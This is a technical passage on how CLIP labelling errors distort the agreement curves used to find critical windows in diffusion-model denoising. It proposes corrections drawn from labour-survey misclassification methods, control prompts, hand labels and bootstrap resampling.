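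The experiments in *Blink of an eye* use only language models. Li, Karan and Chen cut off part of a model's answer, had the model complete it 100 times and checked whether the final answer was the same. They compared the text directly for multiple-choice questions and used an automatic grader for mathematics. They defined a critical window as a rise of more than 50 percentage points in the chance of the same answer between one cut and the next. On a set of mathematics problems, such windows appeared in 17 to 42 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Comparing multiple-choice answers avoids nearly all labelling error, but this isn't possible for image attributes such as the background of a car.

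### Using the timing to reduce bias

The timing matters because a change to the generator may work only if it comes before the attribute settles. Li and Chen suggest that knowing the window for gender could help design a change that acts only during those steps. If label errors put the window a few steps too late, the change would come after gender had settled for most of the generated people.

Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, proposed one such change. They varied the step at which denoising starts and measured FID, a score for how closely a set of generated images resembles real ones. Skipping the earliest steps did little harm up to a point, after which the score worsened sharply. They therefore started a fast sampler just before that point, so that it took its few steps where small random differences most influence the result.

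On small celebrity portraits, a sampler with only five steps produced a larger share of white faces than the training set contained, and starting the sampling late made the faces more diverse. Raya and Ambrogioni measured this on 50,000 pictures with the face classifier DeepFace. They chose the starting step by FID, so they didn't need a labelled curve. In the same study, pairs of individual pictures separated much later than where FID worsened, so no single step can mark when everything settles.

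CLIP has a more direct role in *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), which studied prompts that name a person's gender and job. It found that generators tend to draw the man working and the woman posing for the camera. This difference in layout settles in the first denoising steps, and gender often does too. When the prompt began with one gender and switched to the other later, as few as half of the pictures showed the second gender.

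To fix this, they follow the average of the generator's predictions for "man" and "woman" during the first $K$ steps, then switch to the requested prompt. A larger $K$ removes more of the difference in layout but risks losing the requested gender. To choose $K$, they generated calibration pictures at several values and used zero-shot CLIP to check the gender in each. They took the largest $K$ whose success rate stayed within a set tolerance of the ordinary generator's. This comparison cancels CLIP's errors if they are equally common at every $K$.

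Across four generators, Chakraborty and colleagues' method reduced the difference in layout by 79 to 97 per cent and kept the requested gender in at least 95 per cent of pictures. This is possible only if the generators fix much of the layout before the person's gender. Li and Chen's two experiments suggested the same order, but this result is stronger evidence because Chakraborty and colleagues examined layout and gender in the same pictures and measured layout with a VLM and a pose detector instead of CLIP.

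## What label errors do to an agreement curve

An agreement curve is more sensitive to label errors than a total is. Opposite mistakes partly cancel in a total, but in an agreement curve a pair counts as changed whenever CLIP mislabels only one of its two pictures.

Economists ran into the same problem with employment surveys. The US Current Population Survey interviews the same households in successive months, and researchers compare the answers to see who found or lost a job. Poterba and Summers (1984) pointed out in *Adjusting the Gross Changes Data* that anyone the survey misclassifies in one month but not the next appears to have changed status. When interviewers asked some people about the same week twice, without seeing the first answers, about 5.4 per cent were given a different status the second time. Correcting for such errors raised the share of people whose status stayed the same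 from one month to the next from 92 to 97 per cent, and cut the number of status changes from 12.6 million to 5.2 million.

The effect is even larger for job titles. Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers (2023), in *Unemployment and Endogenous Reallocation over the Business Cycle*, sorted jobs into 21 broad occupations. People who returned to the same occupation after unemployment had about a 20 per cent chance of appearing to have changed it, because the survey coded the two jobs separately.

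The analysis below applies this idea to CLIP's labels and the noise-and-regenerate test. It is new, except for the results with a named source.

### Measured and true agreement

Suppose that an attribute has two values, such as bright and pale, and that CLIP mislabels a fraction $e$ of the pictures of each value. Suppose also that its errors on the two pictures in a pair are independent.

1. If the two pictures really have the same value, their labels match when CLIP is right about both or wrong about both. The probability is $(1-e)^2+e^2$, which equals $1-2e(1-e)$.
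2. If they have different values, their labels match when CLIP is wrong about exactly one of them. The probability is $2e(1-e)$.

Let $A$ be the true agreement, meaning the share of pairs that really have the same value. The measured agreement is then

$$M = A\,[1-2e(1-e)] + (1-A)\,2e(1-e) = A(1-2e)^2 + 2e(1-e)$$

With an error rate of 10 per cent, $M = 0.64A + 0.18$. If the true agreement falls from 1 to 0.5, the agreement measured with CLIP's labels falls from 0.82 to 0.5, which is 32 points instead of 50.

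| CLIP's error rate | Measured agreement if the attribute never changes | Measured fall when true agreement falls by 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96.1% | 46 points |
| 5% | 90.5% | 40.5 points |
| 10% | 82.0% | 32 points |
| 15% | 74.5% | 24.5 points |
| 20% | 68.0% | 18 points |

The middle column gives the highest possible measured agreement when label errors are independent, even if the attribute never changes. The curve still starts at 1 at zero noise, even if the labels are wrong. With a 10 per cent error rate, label errors alone must then lower it by 18 points on the way to high noise. For an evenly split attribute, the curve runs from 1 to 0.5 at any error rate, so its end points don't show how good the labels are.

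### When label errors cause a false drop

The noise level at which those 18 points disappear depends on how much noise it takes before CLIP stops making the same mistake about the regenerated picture as about the original. The correlation $r$ between the two errors is 1 if CLIP is always wrong about both pictures or neither, and 0 if the errors are independent.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two language models both accept the same false statement, based on their error rates and the correlation between their errors. For two pictures with the same error rate, it becomes $e^2 + r\,e(1-e)$. CLIP is then wrong about exactly one picture with probability $2e(1-e)(1-r)$. If the attribute never changes, the measured agreement is

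$$M = 1 - 2e(1-e)(1-r)$$

With an error rate of 15 per cent, $M$ falls from 1 to about 0.75 as $r$ falls from 1 to 0, which is as large as the fall in Li and Chen's background curve. If $r$ fell that far within a few noise steps, the curve would drop steeply and look like it had a critical window, even though the attribute was the same in every picture.

Where CLIP's mistakes lower $r$ depends on what causes them. If they depended on fine detail such as surface texture, $r$ would fall at low noise, well before step 350 of 500, where Li and Chen's car curves begin. But many of CLIP's known mistakes come from the content of the scene, such as the colour of a neighbouring object or how much of the frame the subject fills. Those mistakes persist until the noise is strong enough to change the layout. That happens at high noise, where the critical windows in the car experiment also are, so a false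 drop could appear in the same place as a real one.

Label errors can also hide a change. Suppose CLIP labels a red car "green" because it stands next to a green bus. If the regenerated picture has a yellow car beside the same bus, CLIP may label that car "green" too, and the pair counts as unchanged.

A curve can also fall because CLIP makes more mistakes on the regenerated pictures than on the originals. If it mislabels 5 per cent of both, the ceiling is 90.5 per cent. If it mislabels 5 per cent of the originals but 15 per cent of the regenerated pictures, the ceiling is 81.5 per cent. This shouldn't happen with a perfect generator that adds fresh noise during denoising, because the regenerated pictures would have the same overall distribution as the originals at every noise level, and CLIP's labels would occur in the same proportions. A researcher can check this from the existing labels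 by counting each one at each noise level. If 60 per cent of the originals get the label "male" but only 45 per cent of the heavily noised pictures do, either the generator is producing a different mix of pictures or CLIP's error rates have changed.

### Unequal error rates and more than two values

CLIP mislabels the gender of women more often than that of men, so the ceiling on measured agreement is lower for women. At the error rates Lyu and colleagues measured, two pictures of men get the same label 95.0 per cent of the time and two pictures of women 82.2 per cent. For a set with equal numbers of both, the ceiling is 88.6 per cent. Pairs of one man and one woman get the same label 11.9 per cent of the time, so the measured agreement is $0.886A + 0.119(1-A)$, where $A$ is the true agreement.

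A single average error rate gives nearly the same ceiling here, 88.4 per cent, but it can be misleading when the rates for men and women differ more. If CLIP never mislabelled men but mislabelled 40 per cent of women, the average would be 20 per cent and the formula would give a ceiling of 68 per cent, whereas the true ceiling would be 76 per cent. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) explains that errors can be independent within each class without being independent overall. In this example, a person whom CLIP mislabels once must be a woman, so CLIP is more likely than average to mislabel her again.

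For any number of values, a theorem in *Class2Simi* (2020), a method for training classifiers on unreliable labels, gives the ceiling. If $Q_{ij}$ is the probability that a picture with value $i$ gets label $j$, and all $c$ values are equally common, then two pictures with the same value get matching labels with probability

$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i,j} Q_{ij}^2$$

Researchers have proved that, with at least eight classes, verdicts on whether two labels match are more reliable than the single labels. This helps little with an agreement curve, because at low noise the curve consists almost entirely of pairs that really have the same colour, and label errors affect those pairs most. With ten colours and a 10 per cent error rate spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, only 3.8 per cent of all pairs get a wrong verdict. But nine out of ten pairs have different colours, and label errors rarely make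 these appear to match. Among pairs that really have the same colour, 18.9 per cent get the wrong verdict.

### Chance agreement

At full noise, the regenerated picture has nothing to do with the original except the prompt. If a share $\pi$ of the pictures has one value and the rest have the other, two unrelated pictures agree with probability

$$\pi^2 + (1-\pi)^2$$

Chance agreement is 0.5 for a 50/50 attribute and 0.68 for an 80/20 one. In the 80/20 case, with a 10 per cent error rate, CLIP would give the common label to 74 per cent of the pictures, and chance agreement would be about 0.62. Applying the formula for $M$ to a true agreement of 0.68 gives the same figure.

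Any fixed labelling rule produces an agreement curve that runs from 1 down to chance, even if the rule has nothing to do with the attribute. Suppose a program labelled pictures by whether the top half was lighter than the bottom half, and someone mistook this for a label of the background. The curve would still start at 1 and fall steeply wherever noise erased the pattern of light and dark.

In the noise-and-regenerate test, if the generator is perfect and adds fresh noise while denoising, the original and the regenerated picture are two independent draws from the pictures that could have led to the same noisy image $x_t$. If $q_k$ is the probability that such a draw gets label $k$, the agreement at noise level $t$ is the average of $\sum_k q_k^2$ over all noisy images. Where the noisy image leaves a 70/30 choice between two labels, they match 58 per cent of the time. The curve therefore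 measures how well a noisy image predicts CLIP's label, whether or not that label is correct. A steep fall shows that noise in that range removes whatever the label depends on. Only hand labels can show that the label depends on the attribute in the caption.

### The car curves

Li and Chen's prompt specified a bright car on an empty street, which largely fixed two of the three attributes they tracked, colour intensity and background. If Stable Diffusion had always followed the prompt, true agreement on both would have stayed close to 100 per cent at every noise level, and the falls in those two curves would have come mostly from label errors. Stable Diffusion doesn't always follow prompts, so the falls probably also reflect some real changes in the images.

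The background captions also overlap, since both "city" and "road" fit an empty city street. Suppose every picture showed such a street and CLIP labelled 60 per cent of them "city" and the other 40 per cent "road". Two unrelated pictures would then get the same label 52 per cent of the time, so the curve would fall from 100 to 52 per cent though every background was still a city street. The fall that Li and Chen measured between steps 480 and 490 was 25 points, well under the 48 points in this example.

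Overlapping captions can explain such a steep fall, but ordinary mistakes probably can't. At a 15 per cent error rate, mistakes produce a false drop of 25 points only if $r$ falls from 1 to 0 between two neighbouring points on the curve. By step 480 the noise has already changed each picture a great deal, so $r$ is probably well below 1. If it had fallen to 0.5, losing another 25 points would take an error rate of 50 per cent, which is no better than chance.

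The steep fall is therefore good evidence that something about the scene settles in the first 20 steps of denoising, but weaker evidence that it is the choice between a city, a road and a field. It could instead be the number of buildings in view or the height of the camera, if these influence which of two true captions CLIP prefers. Counting which labels replaced which would help to tell these explanations apart, because changes between "field" and the other two labels would be much better evidence of a change in background than changes between "city" and "road".

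The size curve is the least convincing of the three. It fell by 15 points, which an error rate of about 8 per cent could produce if $r$ fell from 1 to 0 over the same 20 steps. CLIP's error rate for "big", "medium" and "small" is probably far higher, because it did so badly on size in Clark and Jaini's test. The labels may well depend on how much of the frame the car fills, in which case the curve shows when the framing settles.

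The prompt asked for a black and white background, which could make CLIP favour the caption "black or white car", especially when the car is small in the frame. A colour label could then change because the car had become smaller. This can't fully explain the fall in the colour curve, because most of that fall came between steps 450 and 470, while the framing seems to change mainly between steps 470 and 490. Colour intensity is also continuous, so a car near the border between pale and bright needs only a slight change to get a different label. This would make agreement fall gradually and at lower noise.

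### The order of the attributes

Li and Chen concluded that the generator settles size and background before colour, but label errors alone can produce this order. Suppose two attributes settle at the same time, but CLIP labels one perfectly and mislabels the other 10 per cent of the time. When noise has reduced the true agreement for both to 90 per cent, the measured agreement is 90 per cent for the first and 76 per cent for the second. The second curve falls below any given threshold at a lower noise level, so the second attribute seems to settle later in denoising. This could be part of the reason colour came last.

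The position of a curve's steepest part is more reliable than the position of its edges. If $e$ and $r$ stay constant, $M$ is a straight-line function of $A$, so the errors flatten the curve but leave its steepest part in the same place. The edges are where the curve crosses a threshold, so an error in the curve's height moves them, and moves them further when the slope is gentler. The sampling error in the difference between two points on the car curves is about 5 points. An error of that size moves an edge by two steps on the background curve, which loses 2.5 points per step in its steep part, and by ten steps on a gradual curve that loses half a point per step.

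Label errors could have produced Li and Chen's windows or their order, but none of this shows that they did. The agreement figures alone can't distinguish between the two explanations, since agreement would fall under either. Even without label errors, the order of size and background would be uncertain because their windows overlap.

### The technician curve

The fall in the gender curve for laboratory technicians, from over 80 per cent at step 80 to roughly 50 per cent at step 84, is much harder to explain by label errors. If nobody's apparent gender had changed, agreement would have stayed above about 89 per cent with the error rates that Lyu and colleagues measured, or 82 per cent if every technician had been a woman. Label errors alone would have to occur 50 per cent of the time to bring agreement down to 50 per cent. Goggles, masks and hairnets may make technicians harder to label than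 other people, but even a 20 per cent error rate would lower agreement only to 68 per cent.

Independent label errors would make the true fall larger than the measured one. With the error rates from Lyu and colleagues and equal numbers of men and women, a measured fall in agreement from 80 to 50 per cent corresponds to a true fall from 89 to 50 per cent, or 39 points instead of 30. With the lower error rates that Teo and colleagues found on celebrity portraits, the true fall is 32 points. The pictures here were also portraits, and Li and Chen used the same small version of CLIP, so 32 points is probably the better estimate.

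Correcting for label errors hardly moves the window. If agreement falls in a straight line between steps 80 and 84, the measured curve crosses 75 per cent at about step 80.7 and the curve corrected with the rates from Lyu and colleagues at about step 81.4, a shift of less than one step out of 100. It is harder to say whether gender was completely settled at step 80, because agreement a little above 80 per cent could mean that about one technician in ten still changed gender, or nearly one in five, depending on CLIP's error rate.

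Agreement of about 50 per cent at step 84 is also weaker evidence of an even gender mix than it seems, because chance agreement changes very little near an even split. With 200 pictures, a measured 50 per cent is compatible with a long-run value of up to 57 per cent, which is the chance agreement when CLIP labels 69 per cent of the technicians as one gender. Counting the labels directly would give a more precise estimate of the mix.

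### A control for label errors

A researcher can measure the false drop with a control that keeps the attribute fixed while the rest of the picture changes. For gender, the researcher generates pictures from "a female laboratory technician" and "a male laboratory technician", then runs the noise-and-regenerate test with the same prompts and CLIP captions. As long as the generator follows the prompt, any disagreement between the labels comes from a CLIP mistake.

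The control measures the ceiling separately at each noise level, so it includes the fall in $r$, which a confusion matrix leaves out. Call the control's agreement $C$. If the error rates for the two values are similar, the true agreement is roughly

$$A = \frac{M + C - 1}{2C - 1}$$

If the main curve is at 0.66 and the control at 0.82, the true agreement is 0.48/0.64, or 0.75. If the control drops steeply at the same steps as the main curve, the critical window may be an artefact.

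Naming the gender in this control may make people look more stereotypical and so easier to label, which would set the ceiling too high. Generators also sometimes ignore part of a prompt, which would set the ceiling too low. Looking through a few dozen of the control pictures at high noise would show how often this happens.

The same approach works for backgrounds, with prompts such as "a car in a field" and "a car on a city street". It doesn't work for the size captions, because no prompt can fix an unclear definition. Those captions need rewriting first, for example to state the share of the picture's width that the car takes up, which an object detector can measure without CLIP.

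### Hand-labelled pairs

Labelling some of the original and regenerated pictures by hand gives the true agreement, CLIP's error rate and the correlation between its errors. Only part of the curve needs to be labelled. For the car experiment, 250 originals and their regenerated versions at four noise levels around the window make 1,250 pictures. Three judgements of each picture would cost about $64 per attribute at the rate Zhang and colleagues paid for simple questions about clothing.

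People should label the pictures separately and in random order, without seeing which ones form a pair. In the employment survey, about 3 per cent of people got a different status when the second interviewers had the first answers, compared with 5.4 per cent when they didn't. Poterba and Summers attribute the lower figure partly to interviewers who used the first answers as a guide. An annotator who sees both pictures side by side could also tend to give them the same label.

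People often disagreed about colour and background in the audit by Yin and colleagues, so a curve drawn from one person's hand labels would also contain false changes. Taking the majority of three people's answers reduces these false changes, and dropping pictures without a majority reduces them further, though the curve then covers only the clearer pictures.

*Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) also estimates error rates without hand labels. It compares each example's label with those of its two nearest neighbours, which it assumes have the same true label, and calculates the error rates from the pattern of agreement among the three. Lightly noised copies of a picture should meet that assumption, but the method also needs errors that are independent given the true label, and CLIP tends to repeat its mistakes on similar pictures. If its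 error rate is 10 per cent and $r$ is 0.5, labels for pictures with the same value agree 91 per cent of the time, and a calculation that assumes independence gives an error rate of 4.7 per cent, less than half the true one.

### Correcting the table of pairs

The correction for single proportions, which Teo and colleagues applied to image generators, has a version for pairs. Let $F$ be a table of the original pictures' labels against the regenerated pictures' labels, and let $F^*$ be the same table for the true values. If $Q$ is the confusion matrix, with one row for each true value, then

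$$F = Q^{\mathsf T} F^* Q \qquad\text{and so}\qquad F^* = (Q^{\mathsf T})^{-1} F\, Q^{-1}$$

The matrix appears twice because CLIP can mislabel either picture. Poterba and Summers used this equation to correct the employment survey, and Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers used it for occupations. Suppose CLIP's error rate is 10 per cent for both values and the labels agree in 66 per cent of pairs from a balanced set. The table $F$ then has 33 per cent in each matching cell and 17 per cent in each other cell. The correction turns these into 37.5 and 12.5 per cent, so the true agreement is 75 per cent.

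Correcting a proportion for label errors multiplies its sampling error by $1/(1-2e)$, where $e$ is the label error rate. Correcting both sides of a pair multiplies it by the square of that factor, so a sampling error of 3 points becomes nearly 5 at a 10 per cent error rate, more than 8 at 20 per cent and nearly 19 at 30 per cent. For an attribute that CLIP labels badly, a corrected curve based on 250 pictures would be too noisy to locate a window.

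The more serious limitation is that the equation assumes independent errors. Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers state this as the first of three assumptions. The others are that as many people are miscoded from occupation A to B as from B to A, and that the right code is more likely than a wrong one. CLIP's errors are not independent at low noise, where the two pictures are nearly identical. If the labels agree 90 per cent of the time and the error rate is 10 per cent, the correction gives an impossible true agreement of 112.5 per cent, so CLIP must be repeating some of its mistakes. If the error rate is right and errors are equally correlated in matching and non-matching pairs, $r$ must be at least 0.44.

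A wrong assumption about $r$ can even reverse the conclusion. Poterba and Summers (1986), in *Reporting Errors and Labor Market Dynamics*, concluded that the raw data overstate how much people move between jobs and unemployment by more than a factor of two, but they described their findings as not definitive because of their assumptions about how errors arise. Feng, Hu and Sun (2025), in *A Generalized Model of Misclassification Errors and Labor Force Dynamics*, allowed for misclassification that persists from one interview to the next and for more complicated true movements, and concluded that the raw data understate how much people move.

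Researchers who detect changes in land use from satellite maps have the same problem, since an error in either map shows up as a change. NERC CEH's *Estimating false-positive rates in detection of land-use change based on classification accuracy* examines how map errors affect the estimated change. *Simulating error propagation in land-cover change analysis* found, using simulated maps, that correlation between the errors at two dates affects both the detection of real changes and the number of errors in the change map. *Interpreting the change detection error matrix* (van Oort, 2007) calculates the accuracy twice, once with uncorrelated errors for a pessimistic estimate and once with the greatest possible correlation for an optimistic one.

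The same could be done for an agreement curve. With a measured agreement of 66 per cent and an error rate of 10 per cent, the true agreement is 75 per cent if the errors are independent and 66 per cent if CLIP always makes the same errors on both images. Drawing both curves would show whether the window holds under both assumptions. The true agreement could still fall outside this range, because the range leaves out errors that hide changes, as when the green bus gives two differently coloured cars the same label.

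### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa, which Ghosh and colleagues used to compare GenEval with human judgments, can also put agreement curves on one scale when their chance agreement differs. A curve of kappa against noise starts at 1 and ends near 0 for every attribute. If chance agreement is 0.68, a measured agreement of 0.84 gives a kappa of 0.5.

Using kappa would make the car curves easier to compare, because a prompt for a bright car probably gives the colour labels a high chance agreement, but it wouldn't remove label errors. With a 10 per cent error rate and independent errors, the highest possible kappa is 0.64 for a 50/50 attribute and 0.53 for an 80/20 attribute, even if the attribute never changes. Two attributes with equally accurate labels can therefore have different kappa curves because one of them is less evenly split. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) also warns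 that data above the usual kappa thresholds can still give misleading scores.

### A second labeller

Another check is to label the same pictures with a VLM judge and redraw the curve. If CLIP produced a false window by confusing the car's colour with the background's, a judge that doesn't make this mistake should give a curve without that window. Two curves that fall most steeply at the same steps are therefore better evidence than one, particularly if the labellers work in different ways.

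Agreement between two labellers on individual pictures is less informative, because they can share a mistake. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* gives an example in which the reference labels are 90 per cent correct. A classifier that is only 80 per cent correct can match those labels as often as a much better one if it repeats all their mistakes.

Choosing a labeller from a different family of models doesn't remove this problem. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of language models on true and false statements, reading each model's verdicts with classifiers trained on its internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. The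 models' own error rates mattered about as much as the correlation, so a more accurate second labeller may help more than a less similar one. The study used text, so the same numbers shouldn't be expected for CLIP and a VLM labelling images.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without hand labels. They present each statement and its opposite separately to both models. A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one, so if both models do this, they share an error. For pictures, a researcher could ask two VLM judges whether the car fills more than half the picture's width, and separately whether it fills half or less. The test misses cases in which a judge answers both questions wrong, because those answers are consistent with each other. The test doesn't work on CLIP in its usual form, because CLIP always picks exactly one caption.

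A second labeller cannot resolve the ambiguity when captions overlap. If the captions are "city", "road" and "field" and the picture shows a city street, a VLM would have to choose between two correct answers, as CLIP does.

### Resampling by original picture

Every point on an agreement curve uses the same original pictures, so if CLIP mislabels an original, the mistake can lower the agreement at many noise levels at once. Error bars that treat the points as independent samples therefore give the wrong uncertainty for the difference between points, and so for the edges of a window.

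A bootstrap that resamples whole originals solves this.

1. Draw 250 originals at random from the 250, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Take all the regenerated pictures that belong to each one, at every noise level, and recalculate the curve for each attribute.
3. Record the edges of each window and the order of the attributes.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times.

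The spread of the edges shows how precisely the data locate the window. The share of repetitions in which colour falls at lower noise than size shows how reliable their order is. Yin and colleagues similarly resampled the 48 objects in their prompts 2,000 times, drawing whole objects so that multiple pictures of one object would not count as independent observations.

Grouping matters even more if a researcher regenerates each original several times to smooth the curve. Ten regenerations of 250 originals give 2,500 pairs, but pairs that share an original tend to agree or disagree together. If the correlation between their outcomes is 0.2, the 2,500 pairs give only as much information as about 890 independent pairs, so error bars based on 2,500 would be about 40 per cent too narrow.

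Resampling measures only the uncertainty from having a limited number of pictures. If CLIP mislabels a certain kind of street scene, the same wrong labels appear in every resample. A drop can therefore be false even when the interval around the window is narrow, and the researcher still needs the control or the hand-labelled pairs to rule that out.
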